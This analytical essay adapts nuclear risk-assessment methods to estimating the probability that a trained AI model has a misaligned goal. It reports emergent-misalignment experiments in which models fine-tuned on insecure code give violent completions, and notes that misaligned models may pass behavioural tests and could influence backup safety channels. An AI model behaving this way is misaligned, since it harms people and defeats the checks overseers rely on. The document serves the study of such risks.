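The estimated frequency for a plant with no losses is above zero, and the estimate for a plant with four is lower than its own record would suggest, because some of those losses may be due to chance. If the counts had varied only as much as chance predicts, the population curve would have been a spike at 0.1 and every plant would have received nearly the same estimate. Each plant's own record would have counted for more if the counts had varied much more than they did.

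This example treats α and β as known once the analyst has fitted them. In the full method she is uncertain about them too, and the first stage gives her a distribution over possible population curves. With records from only three or four plants, that distribution would be wide.

The analyst also has to decide which units belong in the population. According to a report in the NRC's archive, pumps from different manufacturers may have different failure-rate distributions, so combining their data may mix two or more distributions. The report is about how far apart two such distributions must be before anyone could distinguish them using failure data.

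The population curve shows how much estimates differ from reactor to reactor, but it is easy to mistake for uncertainty about one reactor. Siu and colleagues collected estimates of total core damage frequency for 61 American reactors and found a range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of about 5 in 100,000. The owner of one of these reactors can't tell from this range how far the estimate for that reactor might be wrong.

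### From component rates to core damage

At the plant with four losses of cooling water, the curve for the frequency of such losses has a mean of 0.2 per year. Core damage also requires both the emergency pump and the backup system to fail. The pump's failure probability has a median of 1 in 1,000 demands and an error factor of 3, and the backup system's has a median of 1 in 100 and an error factor of 10. The analyst needs a curve for the product of these three quantities, which is the frequency of core damage.

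Most studies get one by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value at random from each curve, treats the values as true, and calculates the core damage frequency they imply. Three rounds might look like this:

| Loss of cooling water, per year | Pump fails | Backup fails | Core damage, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0008 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| 0.22 | 0.0017 | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| 0.19 | 0.0011 | 0.09 | 19 |

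After many thousands of rounds, the results in the last column form a curve with a median of about 1.8 per million years and a mean of about 6.7. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are roughly 0.13 and 26. An analyst who had multiplied the plant's mean of 0.2 by the two medians would have got 2 per million years, less than a third of the curve's mean. About three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the results comes from the backup system, so testing the backup would narrow the curve far more than collecting another year of cooling-water records.

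Plain random draws can miss part of a curve by chance. Latin hypercube sampling avoids this by dividing each curve into slices of equal probability and drawing once from each, so it generally needs fewer rounds. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) covers both methods in its course for risk analysts, with worked spreadsheet examples.

In a real study, each round runs through every fault tree and event tree, and the computer adds up the frequencies of all the paths to core damage. The total is usually less uncertain, in relative terms, than the individual paths, because some frequencies will be higher than expected and others lower. If ten independent paths have the same median and an error factor of 10 each, their sum has an error factor of about 3. This reduction depends heavily on independence, so the program must use a single draw for all components that share an unknown rate.

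### What the regulator does with the curve

Plant owners often ask the NRC for permission to change something, such as how long a pump may be out of service for repairs. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, the agency compares the plant's core damage frequency, and the increase the change would cause, with numerical guidelines. The threshold for a small increase is one in a million per reactor-year. The 2011 edition, which Siu and colleagues quote, calls for mean values in the initial comparison.

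Using the mean instead of the median can change whether an increase in risk falls below the threshold. Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to allow longer repair times, which would make the emergency pump fail 50% more often and raise the frequency of core damage through this path by the same proportion. The increase is 0.9 per million years using the median, just below the threshold, but 3.3 per million years using the mean, well above it.

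Siu and colleagues admit that the mean has no intuitive meaning. They defend it because it is easy to compute and to compare with a limit, and because it depends on the whole curve, whereas the median is unaffected by how far the upper tail extends. They add that decision theory supports using it under certain conditions. The mean frequency of a rare accident very nearly equals the analyst's probability that one will happen in the next year, so somebody who wants as few accidents as possible across many plants and years should compare means. Unlike medians, means can also be added to get the mean for a whole fleet, so 100 reactors with an average mean frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year have a total mean of 5 in 1,000 per year, however uncertain each estimate is.

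While drafting the guide, NRC staff considered comparing a high percentile, such as the 90th, with the guideline as well as the mean, but settled on the mean alone. Two plants can therefore have the same result even if one estimate is well supported and the other is not. The NRC partly makes up for this by treating the guideline's boundaries as blurred and by not deciding cases on the numerical results alone. Even so, when the mean depends heavily on the top few percent of a curve, trusting it means trusting the engineers' judgement about that tail.

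### Whether later studies answered the Lewis group

In 1978 the Lewis group complained that the error bands in WASH-1400 were too narrow by an unknown amount. The causes it cited included thin data, weak statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty between stages of the calculation. Bayesian updating and Monte Carlo simulation address the last two fairly directly, because the analyst states a probability distribution for every input and the computer carries all of them through to the final result.

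In the early 1980s Garrick worked on industry-sponsored studies of the Zion and Indian Point nuclear plants. Siu and colleagues single out these studies for their systematic treatment of uncertainty, fires, floods and earthquakes. WASH-1400 had contained only a cursory analysis of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and no numerical estimates for core damage from earthquakes or from fires in general. In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, its own study of five plants. In most of these later studies, the 95th percentile for core damage frequency was nearly ten times the 5th, or more.

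The later bands aren't obviously wider than WASH-1400's, which extends a factor of five either way and so has ends 25 times apart. If those ends are comparable to the 5th and 95th percentiles, a later study with a ratio of ten between its percentiles reported less uncertainty than WASH-1400, which Lewis's group had criticised for understating its uncertainty. The narrower band may have been justified, since the later study drew on more operating experience and examined individual plants in detail. But the width of the bands alone can't show that later studies had met the criticism.

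Siu and colleagues report that published bands typically cover only uncertainty about the numbers in a model. NRC guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, separates this from uncertainty about whether the model is right and about what it omits. Analysts usually deal with doubts about the model by rerunning it with different assumptions, as NUREG-1150 did when it gave separate earthquake results for two rival sets of hazard estimates. They typically don't quantify omissions, although Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 adding a line for them to the list of scenarios. A French study revealed one such omission when it found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent during shutdown and low-power operation as at full power.

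Many analysts have since stopped reporting uncertainty bands. Owners typically send the NRC core damage estimates without a numerical uncertainty, and the industry's standard requires analysts to describe uncertainties but not to quantify them. In 2018 Garrick complained, "Some do uncertainty analysis, some don't." He was surprised that the profession was still struggling with something so basic.

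### Countable events, similar units and a stable process

The arithmetic in this section requires countable events, units similar enough that data from one can inform estimates for others, and a process that stays much the same during the count. Anyone applying it to trained AI models will have to find a substitute for each of these conditions. A dispute after the 2011 Fukushima accident shows how much the estimates depend on these conditions even for reactors.

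Several authors set aside the event trees and divided the number of reactor accidents by the number of years reactors had run. They used much the same history, but the results that Siu and colleagues collected range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 per reactor-year. One estimate, 8 in 10,000, is based on eleven accidents at power reactors worldwide, with Fukushima's three damaged reactors counted separately. Another, 2 in 10,000, is based on only three accidents, with Fukushima counted as one.

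Risk studies try to prevent this by defining the event in advance. NUREG-1150 defined core damage in a pressurised-water reactor as starting when the water fell to the top of the fuel, with no prospect of prompt reflooding. For boiling-water reactors, the threshold was two feet above the bottom of the fuel. Other studies used different thresholds, but an operator can measure a water level, and there is no comparable way to determine that a model has a misaligned goal.

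The highest of the post-Fukushima estimates came from dividing three accidents by the 1,900 reactor-years run by boiling-water reactors with the same broad types of containment as Fukushima's. This treats those reactors as alike, but Siu and colleagues object that they differ in their cooling systems, their number of emergency generators and their exposure to floods and earthquakes. They regard whole plants as too different to pool in this way, though they consider similar components close enough. Some evidence supports their view of components. When the NRC compared the operating records of selected components with the values that risk studies had used, the two generally agreed. A similar comparison for whole safety systems found reasonably good agreement for four types out of five, and the fifth had too little operating experience to judge.

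Siu and colleagues also argue that old accidents are weak evidence about present plants, because owners and regulators made changes after each one. In the mid-1990s, risk studies implied about one core damage accident per century for a fleet of 100 American reactors. More recent studies imply about half that, because both the plants and the models improved. At the recent average of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core damage accident in the 3,839 reactor-years to 2013 would have been 17%. Three Mile Island therefore doesn't refute the modern estimates, even if one ignores the changes made since.

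Discounting past accidents because they led to improvements is convenient for a regulator, though. If every accident leads to improvements, no record of accidents could ever count for much against the estimates. Siu and colleagues concede that analysts should re-examine their methods if the estimates differ greatly from the accident record. Otherwise, the main check on a core damage frequency is indirect, through data on pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates.

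## Nuclear precedents for an unknown but fixed fact

Reactor safety depends partly on facts that analysts can't establish by counting events, because the events happen once or never. A particular concrete wall either would or would not survive a particular earthquake, and molten fuel that reaches the steel wall of a containment building either melts through it or doesn't. A trained model's goal seems to be a similar case. Nuclear analysts have put numbers on such questions since at least the 1980s, usually keeping some form of the curve p(φ), though the meaning of φ varies from case to case.

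### The strength of a wall

Engineers describe how hard an earthquake shakes a site by the peak acceleration of the ground, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. A structure's capacity is the shaking at which it fails, on the same scale. Nobody knows the exact capacity of a wall in a working plant, and the only conclusive way to find out would be to destroy it. Analysts therefore write it as

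A = Am × εR × εU

where Am is their best estimate, εR varies from one earthquake to the next, and εU is a fixed but unknown correction to the estimate. Both ε terms have lognormal distributions with a median of 1. Their spreads, βR for randomness and βU for ignorance, are the standard deviations of their logarithms.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) technical document 724 divides sources of error into randomness and uncertainty. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a wall in different rhythms and from different directions. The agency treats these differences as randomness, and the strength of the wall's material and the stiffness of the structure as uncertainty. Damping, which is how quickly a structure absorbs vibration, is treated as partly random and partly uncertain. The randomness therefore comes mostly from the earthquake, while the wall's strength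 is fixed but not known exactly.

Salmon and Whittaker (2015), in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis*, take their definition of fragility from a 1984 paper by R. P. Kennedy and M. K. Ravindra. It is the frequency of failure at a given level of shaking, or the share of earthquakes of that strength that would break the wall. If analysts knew εU, they could draw one curve of this share against the strength of the shaking. Since they don't, they draw a family of curves, one for each level of confidence Q:

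F(a, Q) = Φ[(ln(a/Am) + βU Φ⁻¹(Q)) / βR]

Here a is the peak acceleration. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The analysts have confidence Q that the true share of failures is no higher than F. At 95% confidence, Φ⁻¹(Q) is 1.645, which amounts to assuming that the wall is weaker than the best estimate by 1.645 standard deviations of their ignorance about its strength.

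In an example with invented numbers, a wall has Am = 0.9g, βR = 0.25 and βU = 0.35, and the earthquakes peak at 0.6g.

| Confidence Q | Median capacity assumed | Share of 0.6g earthquakes that break the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.60g | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.90g | 5% |
| 95% | 0.51g | 75% |

To average over the whole family, analysts combine the two spreads into βC = √(βR² + βU²) = 0.43. Their probability that the next 0.6g earthquake will bring the wall down is then Φ[ln(a/Am)/βC], or 17%. They would get only 5% if they treated their best estimate of the capacity as exact.

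A second invented wall has the same median capacity and the same total spread, but all of the spread is ignorance (βR = 0 and βU = 0.43). Any two earthquakes with the same peak would affect this wall in the same way. Each sloping curve becomes a step, because the wall never fails below its capacity and always fails above it, and the analysts are unsure only about where the step is. The 95% curve steps up at 0.44g, the 50% curve at 0.9g and the 5% curve at 1.83g. At 0.6g, p(φ) has 83% of its weight on φ = 0 and 17% on φ = 1.

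The mean is still 17%, but it no longer includes any variation between earthquakes. It is only a credence that this wall is too weak, like a tester's credence that a model has a misaligned goal. So the framework still works when φ can only be 0 or 1, but the curve then adds no information beyond its mean, because the mean determines the heights of both spikes.

The two walls respond differently to evidence. If the first wall survives a 0.6g earthquake undamaged, the probability that another 0.6g earthquake would break it falls only from 17% to about 10%, because the wall may have survived through luck. For the second wall, the probability falls to zero.

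Engineers often summarise a fragility curve by the level of shaking at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is less than 5%. They call this the "high confidence of low probability of failure" and calculate it as Am × exp(−1.65(βR + βU)). For the first wall it is 0.33g, where the mean probability of failure is about 1%, which Salmon and Whittaker give as the usual equivalent. For the second wall it is 0.44g, where the mean probability is 5%. At a given level of shaking, the second wall either always fails or never fails, so 95% confidence of less than a 5% chance of failure means 95% confidence that it won't fail. An engineer who assumed the usual 1% would understate this wall's risk fivefold. An AI developer who reported "95% confidence of less than a 5% chance" of a misaligned goal in one model would run into a similar problem, because the two percentages would express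 a single 5% credence that the model has such a goal.

For some equipment, the estimated randomness is close to zero. A later IAEA guide, technical document 1937, considers equipment that has to work after an earthquake and estimates how far its strength exceeds the shaking it will receive. The spread of that estimate is 0.42, which the guide divides into 0.09 for randomness and 0.41 for uncertainty, so ignorance accounts for about 95% of the variance. The sources for the total gave no breakdown, so the guide took the 0.09 from another table and calculated the 0.41 by subtracting squares. It also says that many of the factors and their spreads depend on the analysts' judgement. The randomness increases once the analysts account for how the building shakes.

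Analysts can test equipment on a shaking table, but a pass shows only that the equipment's capacity is above the test level, not how far above. According to the IAEA's earlier document, they usually assume that the test level is about the level at which they can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is no more than 5%. This is a convention rather than a calculation. What counts as failure can also be a matter of judgement, according to the same document. For a main structural wall, it generally means damage so severe that the analyst can no longer be sure that pipes and equipment will stay attached. Two engineers might therefore agree about what would happen to the wall but disagree about whether it had failed.

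A full seismic study also needs the frequency of each level of shaking. The second wall fails whenever the shaking exceeds its capacity, so its yearly failure frequency equals the frequency of such earthquakes. Suppose the site experiences more than 0.44g once in 2,000 years, more than 0.9g once in 20,000 and more than 1.83g once in 200,000. The curve for the wall's failure frequency then has a median of one in 20,000 per year and an error factor of 10, like an ordinary curve for a pipe rupture. The analysts have a genuine p(φ) here, even though the wall's capacity is fixed, because the earthquakes recur.

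### Molten fuel on the containment floor

In a severe accident, molten fuel can escape from the reactor vessel and spread across the floor beneath. In a Mark I containment, a design found at many boiling-water reactors, it may reach the steel liner and melt through it. *The Probability of Liner Failure in a Mark-I Containment, Part I* (Theofanous, Yan and Eltawila, 1993) divides this process into physical steps, analyses the mechanism of each, and connects them in a probabilistic framework that allows for uncertainty.

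Their work inspired Stanley Kaplan's technical note *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties* (1993). Kaplan wanted to extract the main ideas of their work for use elsewhere. He compared it with seismic risk assessment and the study of pressurised thermal shock, in which sudden cooling can drive a crack through the wall of a hot, pressurised reactor vessel. He hoped the comparison would encourage analysts to use words such as "probability", "frequency", "variability" and "randomness" consistently.

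Under Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definitions, frequency applies to whatever would differ from one core melt to the next, such as how much fuel pours out. Probability applies to facts about the physics that the analysts don't know but that would be the same in every melt. In an invented example, 30% of core melts produce a large pour and the rest a small one. The analysts have 80% credence that only a large pour can melt the liner and 20% credence that any pour can.

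| What the imagined repetitions hold fixed | φ if only large pours melt the liner (80%) | φ if any pour does (20%) | Probability of liner failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the core melts | 0.3 | 1 | 44% |
| A small pour | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| A large pour | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the top row, frequency and probability both contribute. In the middle row, the analysts have specified the accident so fully that the physical laws governing heat and metal determine the outcome. Every repetition would end the same way, like a coin toss repeated exactly. The 20% is the analysts' credence about those laws.

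That makes experiments unusually valuable. One realistic test with a small pour would move the 20% to 0% or 100%. Behavioural tests for a misaligned goal are much less decisive because a misaligned model may pass them.

Without a decisive experiment, the credence depends on expert judgement, and the liner researchers tried to expose that judgement to criticism. A related account, *The probability of Mark-1 liner failure*, describes their "risk-oriented accident analysis methodology", which allowed other research groups to quantify the individual steps independently. The researchers reviewed all relevant earlier work, asked most of the researchers they had cited to comment, and published the comments with their own replies. A critic could then dispute a particular step instead of offering a rival figure for the whole accident.

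The original team still chose the steps and wrote the replies, so a mistake in the overall framework could have remained. Powers, in *The probability of Mark-I containment failure by melt-attack of the liner*, reports a follow-up that added four independent evaluations of parts of the physics, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, two national laboratories and a private company. These evaluations were a stronger check than written comments because each group had to produce its own analysis.

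### Expert weights on rival earthquake models

Seismologists also must assign credences to rival models when they estimate how often a site will shake. Historical records of strong earthquakes often cover only a few centuries, while a complete test of a model would need thousands of years of data. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti 2023) describes how analysts combine the models in a logic tree, which branches on the assumptions they could make rather than on how the plant could behave, as an event tree does. The analysts give each branch a weight, multiply the weights along each path, and use the results to average the models' estimates.

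Suppose a region has one earthquake of about magnitude 4 each year, and analysts want to know how often it has one of magnitude 7. The Gutenberg–Richter law, a standard rule, gives the number of earthquakes of magnitude m as 10^(a − bm), where a and b are constants for the region. Earthquakes become 10^b times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The rule doesn't always hold near a fault, so the tree also includes a model based on an active fault that may lie under the region. The weights and the fault model's answer are invented.

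| Model | Weight | Magnitude-7 earthquakes per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.1 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Active fault | 0.40 | 4.0 |

The weighted average is about 2.3 per 1,000 years. The right-hand column contains frequencies of recurring events, and the weights form a p(φ) over them. The 40% weight on the fault model is a credence, not a frequency, because the fault has either been there all along or doesn't exist.

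Experts disagree about what a weight measures. Zanetti describes it as the analysts' degree of belief that a model is correct, but he also quotes two seismologists, Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn, who treat it as a degree of belief that the model is "the one that should be used". On the first view, a strict expert could give every earthquake model a weight of zero, because they all simplify and so are certainly incorrect. She might still have firm views about which one to use, but no earthquake could prove her right, because the best choice depends partly on the model's purpose.

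Analysts sometimes update the weights with Bayes' theorem, which makes sense only if a weight is something like the probability that its model is correct. A century without a magnitude-7 earthquake would lower the weight of the fault model from 40% to about 33%, and a thousand years without one would lower it to about 3%. The weights would still add up to one if every model in the tree were badly wrong, so they are best understood as credences conditional on one of the listed models being close enough to the truth.

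A credence that a model has a misaligned goal avoids part of this difficulty, because the claim is about one object and can be true even if no simplified theory is exactly right. But this holds only if "has a misaligned goal" has a definite meaning. If testers mean only that it is useful to treat the model as though it had such a goal, they face the seismologists' problem again.

It can also be unclear whose belief a weight represents. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, an American group, set out a procedure that many large studies follow. Some scientists propose models, a panel evaluates them, and a "technical integrator" turns the panel's judgements into weights. The experts can disagree about whether a model is correct, and even hold different probability distributions, as long as they agree that the combined distribution represents them as a group or represents the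 wider scientific community. The final weight may therefore be nobody's credence, whereas Kaplan and Garrick defined a probability as a measure of somebody's state of knowledge.

Zanetti mainly objects to the precision of the weights. He quotes Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill, who ask why someone who struggles to give a precise probability should find it easier to give that probability a precise weight. Panel members often say only that one model is more plausible than another, and somebody else chooses the numbers. One defence is that the numbers merely represent vague beliefs. Zanetti replies that the choice of numbers is then partly arbitrary and can raise or lower the estimated hazard. He would replace precise weights with ranges of probability, ranked by how confident the experts are in them.

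An arbitrary choice of weight matters more when the models' estimates are further apart. In the example, halving the fault model's weight to 0.2 lowers the average only from 2.3 to 1.7 earthquakes per 1,000 years, because the other models also predict some earthquakes. For a yes-or-no fact, the possible answers are 0 and 1, so the average equals the weight on "yes", and halving that weight halves the estimate. An arbitrary weight therefore distorts a credence about a misaligned goal more than it distorts a typical hazard estimate.

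### A program that may be perfect

In the early 1990s, British assessors had to judge the Sizewell B reactor's emergency shutdown system. Either of its two channels can shut the reactor down alone. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that they contain no mistakes, so the assessors required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is much simpler and does not depend on software, so it might have no design faults.

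Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed a way to use that possibility. They call a channel "perfect" if no design fault would cause it to fail critically, however long it ran. (They set aside random hardware failures, which engineers understand better.) A particular finished channel is either perfect or not, and assessors can be confident that it is perfect without being certain. In these respects, perfection is the closest of the nuclear examples to the absence of a misaligned goal.

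Assessors can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels to find how often both fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in ten is hard, and each channel fails on 1% of hard demands and never on easy ones. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands. If the channels fail independently on any given hard demand, both fail together once in 100,000 demands, ten times as often as the one in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

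Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different quantity for the simple channel. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect:

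P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

Assessors can multiply pA and pB here because whether B is perfect does not vary from demand to demand. If they already know both numbers, learning that A has failed on a hard demand tells them nothing more about whether B is perfect. With pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The assessors don't need to know how often an imperfect B would fail, or on which demands. This is useful if the worry is a misaligned model, whose behaviour would be hard to predict. But B must not be able to cause A's failures, and a capable model might find ways to influence the system it was meant to back up.

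In practice the assessors don't know pA and pB. They have a joint distribution over both, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in a test, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the safety requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that some shared fault defeats the whole system, and the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

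where PA and PB are the means of the assessors' distributions, assuming no such fault. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared faults. With the earlier values of one in 1,000 and one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels until each figure was one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

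An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows the kind of fault that C has to cover. Two engines stopped over Europe while other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers to control the pumps, and the one rated healthier was sending correct commands that never arrived. A separate device could have warned the crew, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby blame the requirements, which included a mistaken idea of how to judge the computers' health. They therefore define perfection by whether the system is safe, not by whether it follows its written specification.

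Littlewood and his colleague Andrey Povyakalo later avoided C with an approach in which they "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This holds even if their beliefs about the channels are linked. However, the remaining 15% could include systems that fail every time, so this result alone guarantees only that the probability of failure on the next demand is no more than about 15%.

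The bound treats pB as a frequency, although Sizewell B has only one secondary channel. Littlewood and Rushby admit that pB is harder to interpret than a failure rate. They imagine that B's program was drawn at random from all possible programs, with probabilities that depend on the problem and on how the developers write and check their software. pB is then the share of programs produced this way that would be imperfect for the task, and the assessors' uncertainty about that share is a second-order distribution of the usual kind.

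They call the uncertainty that pB measures irreducible. That is reasonable for the imagined selection, but not for the program that was selected. As they say, a single failure in the final tests would disprove the claim of perfection, and the developers would have to replace the whole channel. The assessors' credence that this program is imperfect would rise to 100%, even if they learned little about the share of imperfect programs in general.

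An assessor could reach the same bound without the population, using only her credence that this particular B is imperfect and her probability that A would fail if B were imperfect. The population still helps her identify the relevant outside evidence, which is how often similar developers using similar checks have produced faulty programs. Littlewood and Rushby point to the good record of aircraft software written under strict guidelines. They also say that nobody has experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they chose a cautious one in 100 for their example, although they thought values down to one in 10,000 credible.

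Even with more experience, assessors would have to decide which programs belong in the population. A population of every program the team might have written would contain a larger share of imperfect programs than one limited to programs that had passed a formal proof, a mathematical check of the code against its specification. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. This relaxes the requirement of strict perfection, but assessors still have to choose the population. Anyone who uses an imagined population of training runs to give a misaligned goal a frequency will have to make a similar choice, without the record available for aircraft software.

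## What could count as the frequency of a misaligned goal

An analyst who draws a curve p(φ) has to say what φ is the frequency of. For a misaligned goal, φ can refer to at least three things: the finished model alone, all the models that the same training process might have produced, or the harmful things that a model does in use. The choice determines whether the curve contains any information that a single credence would leave out.

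### The finished model alone

If every imagined repetition uses the same finished model, every repetition gives the same answer. φ is 0 if the model has no misaligned goal and 1 if it has one, like the failure rate of the wall whose capacity didn't vary between earthquakes. For a tester whose credence is p, the curve is a spike of weight 1 − p at 0 and a spike of weight p at 1. Its mean is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p

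which is the credence she started with.

Since φ is either 0 or 1, φ² equals φ, so the average of φ² is also p, and so is the average of φ¹⁰. Ana and Ben agreed about one toss of their coins but not about two. Two testers who both have a 5% credence can't disagree in that way, because their curves must have the same two spikes. Both curves have variance p(1 − p), or 0.0475, even if one tester has studied the model for a year and the other is guessing.

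Percentiles are no more helpful. A developer with a 5% credence that its model has a misaligned goal could truthfully report 90% confidence that φ is zero, which sounds more reassuring but adds no information.

The tester may still be unsure whether to say 5%, or something as low as 2% or as high as 10%. Aven (2010) denies that this makes her probability an uncertain quantity, because that would presume a true probability for her to find. If she can identify what makes her unsure, she should assign that a probability and average over it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the scoring rules used in training was faulty. Her credence in a misaligned goal would be 23% if it was and 3% if it wasn't, so her overall credence is 0.1 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 5%. The 23% and the 3% are credences she would have after checking the rule, not possible values of φ, which is still either 0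 or 1.

### Other runs of the same recipe

φ can be defined more informatively as the share of training runs that would end with a misaligned goal if the developers repeated training with the same model design, data, scoring rules and settings. The runs would differ because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The computer generates these choices from a starting number called a seed, so a new seed generally produces a somewhat different model. The finished model is the result of one such run, so it is like a coin that has been tossed and covered, and whose bias is also unknown.

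Suppose that two analysts, Carla and David, both expect 10% of runs to end that way. Each describes what she or he knows with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over shares between 0 and 1:

p(φ) ∝ φ^(a−1) × (1 − φ)^(b−1), with mean a / (a + b)

Each run that turns out to be misaligned multiplies the Beta(a, b) curve by φ, which adds one to a, and each sound run multiplies it by 1 − φ, which adds one to b. Carla's curve is Beta(1, 9) and David's is Beta(10, 90), so hers counts as much as ten earlier runs and his as much as a hundred. Her 5th and 95th percentiles are about 0.6% and 28%, and his are about 6% and 15%.

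If nobody has examined the finished model, both analysts give it a 10% chance of having a misaligned goal. Suppose the developers then run the recipe again with a new seed, and the analysts learn for certain that the second model is misaligned. Carla's credence about the first model rises to 2/11, or 18%, and David's rises to 11/101, or 11%. Both have learned about the recipe, not about the first model's weights, and Carla's credence rises more because she knew less about the recipe to begin with.

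So for repeated training runs, the second level contains information that the shared 10% leaves out, as it did for Ana's and Ben's coins.

Now suppose the developers audit the first model. The audit misses a misaligned goal 20% of the time and clears a sound model 95% of the time, and the model passes. Both analysts apply Bayes' theorem to their original 10%:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

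The recipe looks only slightly safer after the model passes. Carla's mean for φ falls from 10% to 9.3% and David's from 10% to 9.9%. These changes are small because both expected almost nine models in ten to pass. If the model had failed, their credence that it was misaligned would have risen to 64%, but Carla's mean for φ would have risen only to about 15% and David's to about 10.5%.

| What the analysts learn | Carla's credence about this model | David's credence about this model |
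|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Another run is misaligned | 18% | 11% |
| Ten other runs are sound | 5% | 9% |
| This model passes the audit | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Another run is misaligned and this model passes | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Because the analysts know something about this model that they don't know about the others, the runs are no longer exchangeable, and the mean of p(φ) is no longer the right credence for this model. The mean is still the right probability for the next run. A developer who announced that "about 10% of such models are misaligned" would describe the recipe correctly but mislead people about the model on sale.

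An analyst could make the two numbers match again by redefining φ as the share of misaligned models among runs that pass the audit. On average that share is 2.3%. But the next piece of evidence, such as an odd remark in a transcript, would require an even narrower population. If she defined the population using everything anyone could know about the model, including all its weights, it would contain only copies of this model, and φ would again be 0 or 1.

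A broad population lets her use evidence from other runs, while a narrow one reflects what she knows about this model but leaves her few or no runs to learn from. Reactor analysts face a milder version of this problem. They can narrow the population from all pumps to one pump and still estimate a failure rate, because that pump starts on some demands and fails on others.

### Twelve models, two seeds each

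Researchers have begun to repeat cheap training recipes and count the bad outcomes. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which extra training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They trained each of twelve openly available models twice, with different random seeds, on several thousand examples of code with security holes. They also trained matching controls on secure code.

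Each resulting model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. In one, someone the speaker trusted had betrayed them. A control model wrote about ending the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than its control's.

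Seven of the 24 runs met this standard. Two models were misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The three split results suggest that φ for a fixed recipe can lie between 0 and 1, but some of them may reflect measurement noise as well as real differences between the runs. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than its control, which didn't count as significant. A smaller model scored 1.00 point worse with one of its seeds, which did count as significant.

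Two runs also reveal little about φ for any one model. An analyst who began with a flat curve, Beta(1, 1), would end up with the following:

| Misaligned runs out of two | Mean of φ | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2% to 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 14% to 86% |
| 2 | 75% | 37% to 98% |

She could narrow these ranges by pooling all 24 runs, but the models were too different. Only models with more than 200 billion weights were misaligned with both seeds, and size was correlated with the severity of the misalignment. Pooling them would repeat the mistake that Siu and colleagues saw in treating different reactors as alike.

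The experiment also showed that φ depends heavily on details of the recipe. Training lasted about 40 steps. In five of the seven misaligned cases, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier stopping point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. A recipe that stopped there would have a much lower φ, even with the same data and starting model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. An analyst who says "the same recipe" therefore has to specify it closely, and has little reason to assume that similar recipes have similar values of φ.

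Other experiments also suggest that results vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models whose extra training differed only in the seed. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies models that learn to cheat on coding tests, used four or five training runs per condition to allow for such differences.

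All these experiments repeated a short, final stage of training on models that were already trained. They can't show how φ would vary if the developers started again from new random weights, which would take months for a large commercial model. For the full training recipe, p(φ) would depend mostly on judgement. The experiments also measured what the models wrote or did in tests, and completing a sentence violently doesn't show that a model has a persistent aim.

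### Whether imagined runs are legitimate

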